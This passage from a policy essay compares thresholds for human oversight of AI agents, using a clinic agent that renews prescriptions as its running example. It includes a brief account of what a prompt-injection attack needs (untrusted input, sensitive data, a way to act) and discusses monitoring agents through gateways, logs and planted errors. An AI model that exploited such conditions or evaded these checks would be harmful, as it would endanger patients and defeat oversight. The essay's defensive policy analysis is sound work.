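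Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, support the idea that an agent's permissions can matter more than its independence. Judging by actions alone, they rate a fully autonomous agent that only reads as less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. Their example also exposes a loophole, because an assistant that fills in the transfer for a person to submit may not need write access.

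One objection is that the rule covers far too much. Booking an appointment, saving a draft and reordering gloves are all writes, and ordinary software has done them for decades. The rule also doesn't cover a read-only agent that tells a nurse the wrong dose.

Supporters could narrow the rule by adding conditions. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, recommends a "rule of 2", which Nannini and colleagues trace to the programmer Simon Willison and a later version by Meta. Without human oversight, an agent should not combine all three of these properties:

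- It processes input from untrusted sources.
- It has access to sensitive data.
- It takes autonomous action that affects people.

The rule makes sense as a defense against prompt injection. An attacker needs a way to get text into the agent, something worth stealing and a way to act, so removing any one of them makes the attack much harder. But the rule is a poor general threshold for oversight. An agent that books appointments takes calls from anyone, can see patient data and changes the schedule, so it has all three properties. An agent that updates medication lists using only the practice's own laboratory results arguably has just two, because its input is trusted. The rule would therefore require oversight for booking an appointment but not for changing a medication list, which is riskier.

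### Activity and consequence

Other proposals scale the duties to what the agent does and how much harm an error could cause. FDA (2026) suggested this for medical devices, using its two axes. Hacker and Holweg propose a "traffic light" system in which the authorization an agent needs for a task depends on the operational risk.

Mike Hsu, who formerly led the US regulator of national banks, and his colleagues have worked out the most detailed version, for banks and other financial companies. The company deploying an agent would write a profile stating how independently the agent works, in what setting, which of 12 classes of action it may and may not take, and what controls contain it. The classes range from reading data to creating other agents. Tests can disprove the profile, for example by showing that the agent's login permits a class of action the profile rules out.

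The company would normally lose the profile if it let the agent take a more consequential class of action or removed a critical control. This would cover a customer's decision to stop reviewing prescriptions, a change that FDA's questions leave out. Hsu and colleagues offer the profile as a shared form of evidence, not as a law, but a regulator could require one. They see a need for it partly because, in April 2026, US banking agencies left agentic AI out of their guidance on managing model risk.

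Nannini and colleagues would go further and set the level of oversight for each action while the agent is running. For example, if an agent uses a credit-scoring model and the score falls close to the cutoff, a person should review that case even if similar cases go through automatically.

A scheme this flexible invites disputes about how to classify an agent, and the company that fills in the form has an interest in a lenient classification. Hsu and colleagues' scheme has three levels of assurance. At the lowest, the company reports the agent's profile itself and nobody tests the agent, so the company could report that a physician approves every renewal when that doesn't happen in practice.

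One proposal is to judge human approval by the logs. If reviewers approve almost everything within seconds and never edit or reject a proposal, the agent counts as more autonomous, regardless of its settings. A company could also plant wrong proposals, intercept them before they take effect, and count how many its reviewers catch. This is a good idea because it measures a clinic's own reviewers, which experiments on other clinicians can't do. A small practice could also learn from this, though slowly. If it planted one error a week for 50 weeks and its physician caught 35, the true catch rate would probably be between 56% and 81%.

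### Actions that are hard to reverse

Human attention is scarce, so some proposals reserve it for mistakes that nobody can undo, which could let other actions run without interruption. Nannini and colleagues argue that reviewing an agent's irreversible actions afterward is not enough when the remaining risk to health, safety or fundamental rights is unacceptable. They recommend confirmation before high-impact actions, an undo function where possible, and limits that the customer can adjust. Hacker and Holweg want legislators to list legal acts that nobody may delegate to an agent.

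*From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes a technical weakness in confirmation. The approval may cover an earlier version of the action than the one the agent carries out. Suppose a physician approves a renewal at 9:00, a worrying potassium result arrives at 11:00, and the agent sends the prescription at noon. The approval was then based on outdated information. The remedy is to tie each approval to one exact action and cancel the approval if the underlying facts change. EU payments law already does part of this by linking the customer's confirmation to a specific amount and payee.

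Companies may also object that constant pauses defeat the purpose of an agent. Nannini and colleagues suggest pausing only the steps that depend on the action awaiting approval. The clinic agent could file the claim for the visit while the renewal waits for a physician's approval.

A more serious problem is that reversibility is a poor guide to harm. Hsu and colleagues classify writing in an internal record as reversible and contacting a customer as hard to reverse. That is accurate, since a clinic can restore a deleted entry but can't unsend a text message. But if reversibility were the only threshold, an appointment reminder would get more oversight than the deletion of an allergy from a chart. Restoring the entry later doesn't help a patient who has already taken the drug. Gardhouse and colleagues make the related point that rollbacks work only if there is a safe state to return to.

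As with FDA's proposed checkpoints, the better test is whether someone is likely to catch the error in time, which also shows when a delay is useful. Holding a renewal for four hours protects the patient only if a pharmacist or a second program checks it in that time, because otherwise the patient still gets the wrong drug, four hours later.

### The whole chain of components

A company could divide an agent into parts that each qualify for an exemption. Hsu and colleagues describe a system in which one agent retrieves data, another constructs a transaction and a third submits it. Because no single agent can do the whole job, Hsu and colleagues would assess the combined action. The Commission's draft rule on combined systems takes a similar approach to the AI Act's listed uses.

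Harm can also come from interactions between systems. Nugteren, in a brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, recalls a stock market crash in which trading algorithms temporarily wiped out nearly $1 trillion within minutes, although no individual system had malfunctioned. Gardhouse and Oueslati, in *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents*, are concerned that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models acknowledges such risks but doesn't explain who should reduce them or how.

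Several parties could take on that responsibility. *Ahead of the Curve*, a 2025 report by the nonprofit The Future Society, spread duties across model developers, agent makers and customers. *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a co-author's talk about the report, emphasized the model developers because they have the most expertise and resources. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a model's developer can't foresee risks that arise only once somebody connects the model to particular tools. The makers of those tools are often outside the Act's main categories.

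Hacker and Holweg consider a regime for "base agents", general-purpose agents that many other companies build on. The company that assembles such an agent would have duties like those of a model developer, so that it deals with shared risks once instead of leaving them to every customer. The main objection, which they also give, is that most of the risk comes from the underlying model, which the Act already regulates. This seems less convincing for an agent that edits patient charts. The model matters, but connecting it to both the medication list and the pharmacy creates a danger that neither connection would create alone. The assembler chooses to make those connections, so it is the natural party to answer for them.

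The hardest question for a chain rule is where the chain ends. The clinic agent relies on a laboratory's instruments, a record system and a pharmacy's computers. If all of their makers had to comply with the rules for agents, some would refuse to connect. A sensible rule would cover only the components whose output shapes the decision, and would put the main duty on whoever assembles the system. Even that rule couldn't serve as a threshold alone, because another rule would have to establish which decisions deserve oversight.

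### The gateway

An agent can do little without access to somebody else's system. Regulators could therefore require banks, public registries and the operators of record systems to identify each agent they let in, limit what it can do and log its actions.

Dey and Viradecha (2026), in *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web*, summarize an influential account by Chan and colleagues, in which infrastructure for AI agents should show who is responsible for an action, shape how agents interact, and help people detect and correct harm. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) explains that people usually control those who act for them through incentives, monitoring and enforcement, but that these may fail with agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. Gardhouse and colleagues urge regulators to look at the tools, permissions and interfaces available to agents, and at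 the laws that already govern them, such as financial regulation.

This approach is attractive in practice because there are far fewer record systems and banks than agents, and because a gateway can apply the same limits whatever an agent's maker claims about it. Nannini and colleagues recommend giving an agent credentials only for the action it is about to take, which a gateway could enforce. The gateway's logs would also show how many actions agents take, a number nobody can now supply for exempt software.

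*From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms* (2026) describes a hospital prototype with this kind of record. A logging component writes each event to a log that nobody can alter, including the user's role, the purpose and the agents involved. The prototype used a conventional model for triage instead of a live language model, so it is better evidence about what to log than about whether the design can contain a modern agent.

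*Beyond Task Success* (2026) points out that these controls can enforce only rules that a system can check using the information it has at that moment. A record system can detect that an authorized agent raised a dose from 5 mg to 10 mg, but it usually can't determine whether the patient needs 10 mg.

A gateway that doesn't make that judgment could still hold every dose change until a professional has reviewed it, or mark the entry as unreviewed so that the next clinician knows to be careful. But somebody has to read the logs and act on the marks, which means paying for staff.

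Identity is also a problem, because an agent that logs in through the screen with an employee's password looks like the employee. Dey and Viradecha note that nobody has settled how an agent created on one platform can prove its identity on another. A company that controls a gateway could also use safety as an excuse to keep out competitors' agents. Publishing the admission criteria and applying them to the company's own agents would reduce that risk.

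### Liability after harm

The last option is to leave the software exempt and let injured people sue. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit of companies and civil society groups, makes the best case for waiting. It wants policymakers to gather evidence, including through sandboxes and testbeds, instead of writing prescriptive rules while so much is uncertain. A rule written now could burden thousands of harmless scheduling agents and still miss the failures that turn out to be serious.

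Desai and Riedl (2026) would look to software engineering before applying rules designed for humans to AI agents. Their argument relies on client-server architecture, in which one program sends requests and another decides whether to accept them. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, they think this architecture arguably constrains AI agents more strongly than the law disciplines human agents. Their arguments and those of Partnership on AI support holding back on new rules, though neither group proposes leaving everything to the courts. But the engineering argument depends on servers refusing bad requests, and a pharmacy's server will accept a properly formatted prescription for the wrong drug.

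Liability is becoming stricter in the EU. The revised Product Liability Directive, which takes effect in December 2026, expressly covers software, and an injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. Nannini and colleagues apply it to a financial agent whose client loses money because of outdated data. That application is doubtful, because the directive covers injury, property damage and lost data but not purely financial loss. A patient harmed by the clinic agent's renewal might have a claim under the directive, but one who only lost €810 to a wrong debit would have to rely on other law.

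Waiting for lawsuits is a problem because victims may never be able to bring one. Interface, a European think tank, says that after an agent causes harm, it is hard to establish what the harm was, who was responsible, and whether anyone could have prevented it. Even a patient who discovered the wrong chart entry behind an injury would have to work out whether the clinic, the agent's maker, the model's developer or the record system was at fault.

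Legal reform could solve some of this. In US negligence law, a claimant often has to show that the harm was foreseeable, which is difficult when an agent does something nobody expected. An article from the Institute for Law & AI proposes relaxing that test for personal injuries caused by autonomous agents, mainly when courts decide whether the defendant owed the victim a duty of care. Courts would still examine the facts closely when deciding whether the defendant breached that duty and was legally responsible for the injury, so that liability doesn't spread too far.

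These reforms help people who know that an agent injured them, but they do little about small losses spread across many people. If an agent overcharges 10,000 patients by €9 each, hardly any of them will sue, even though the total is €90,000. A small software company may also be unable to pay for a serious injury. Nannini and colleagues cite an analysis of insurance for advanced AI which found that traditional insurers are adopting broad exclusions, while specialists cover only narrow risks. Liability is still worth having, but it works much better when another rule has already required the parties to keep records.

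### The clinic agent under each answer

The table applies each approach to the clinic agent, assuming that nobody at the practice reviews its work. The results are inferences. Existing payment and privacy rules would still apply. The result for the purpose test also assumes that the maker honestly sells the agent for renewing routine prescriptions and doing the related paperwork. The reversibility row uses Hsu and colleagues' classes of action, and the chain row treats the renewal as the decision that needs oversight.

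| Where oversight begins | 1. Reads result | 2. Updates chart and medication list | 3. Renews prescription | 4. Files claim | 5. Debits patient | 6. Sends record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Write access | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Activity and consequence | Light duties | Heavy duties | Heavy duties | Light duties | Medium duties | Medium duties |
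| Hard to reverse | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whole chain | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Gateway | Identify and log | Identify and log | Identify and log | Identify and log | Identify and log | Identify and log |
| Liability only | After harm | After harm | After harm | After harm | After harm | After harm |

The approaches differ most clearly at step 2. The purpose test misses a wrong entry in the medication list because the maker sells that function as paperwork, and the reversibility test misses it because the clinic can correct the entry. The write-access rule catches the error but treats it the same as rescheduling an appointment.

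The approaches also sometimes cover too much. The reversibility test covers the debit in step 5, even though EU patients can reclaim a direct debit fairly easily. The chain rule covers step 1 because the renewal depends on it. That is right for the clinic agent but would be excessive if the agent only showed the result to a physician. Scaling by activity and consequence produces the fewest errors in the table, partly because the table assumes that someone has classified each step correctly.

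Several of these approaches would work better together. Identification and logging at the gateway are easy enough to require of any agent with write access, including one that only books appointments. Human review or a hold could then apply to actions where an error is likely to do serious harm before anyone notices, and to the earlier steps those actions depend on. The practice could let the agent copy laboratory results into the chart without review, but a professional would have to check any change to the medication list before the agent relied on it for a renewal. These checks would take up some of the time the agent saves, and whether the extra safety justifies that depends on how often the agent gets the list wrong. The practice could start to estimate that rate from the gateway's logs and regular checks of a sample of entries.
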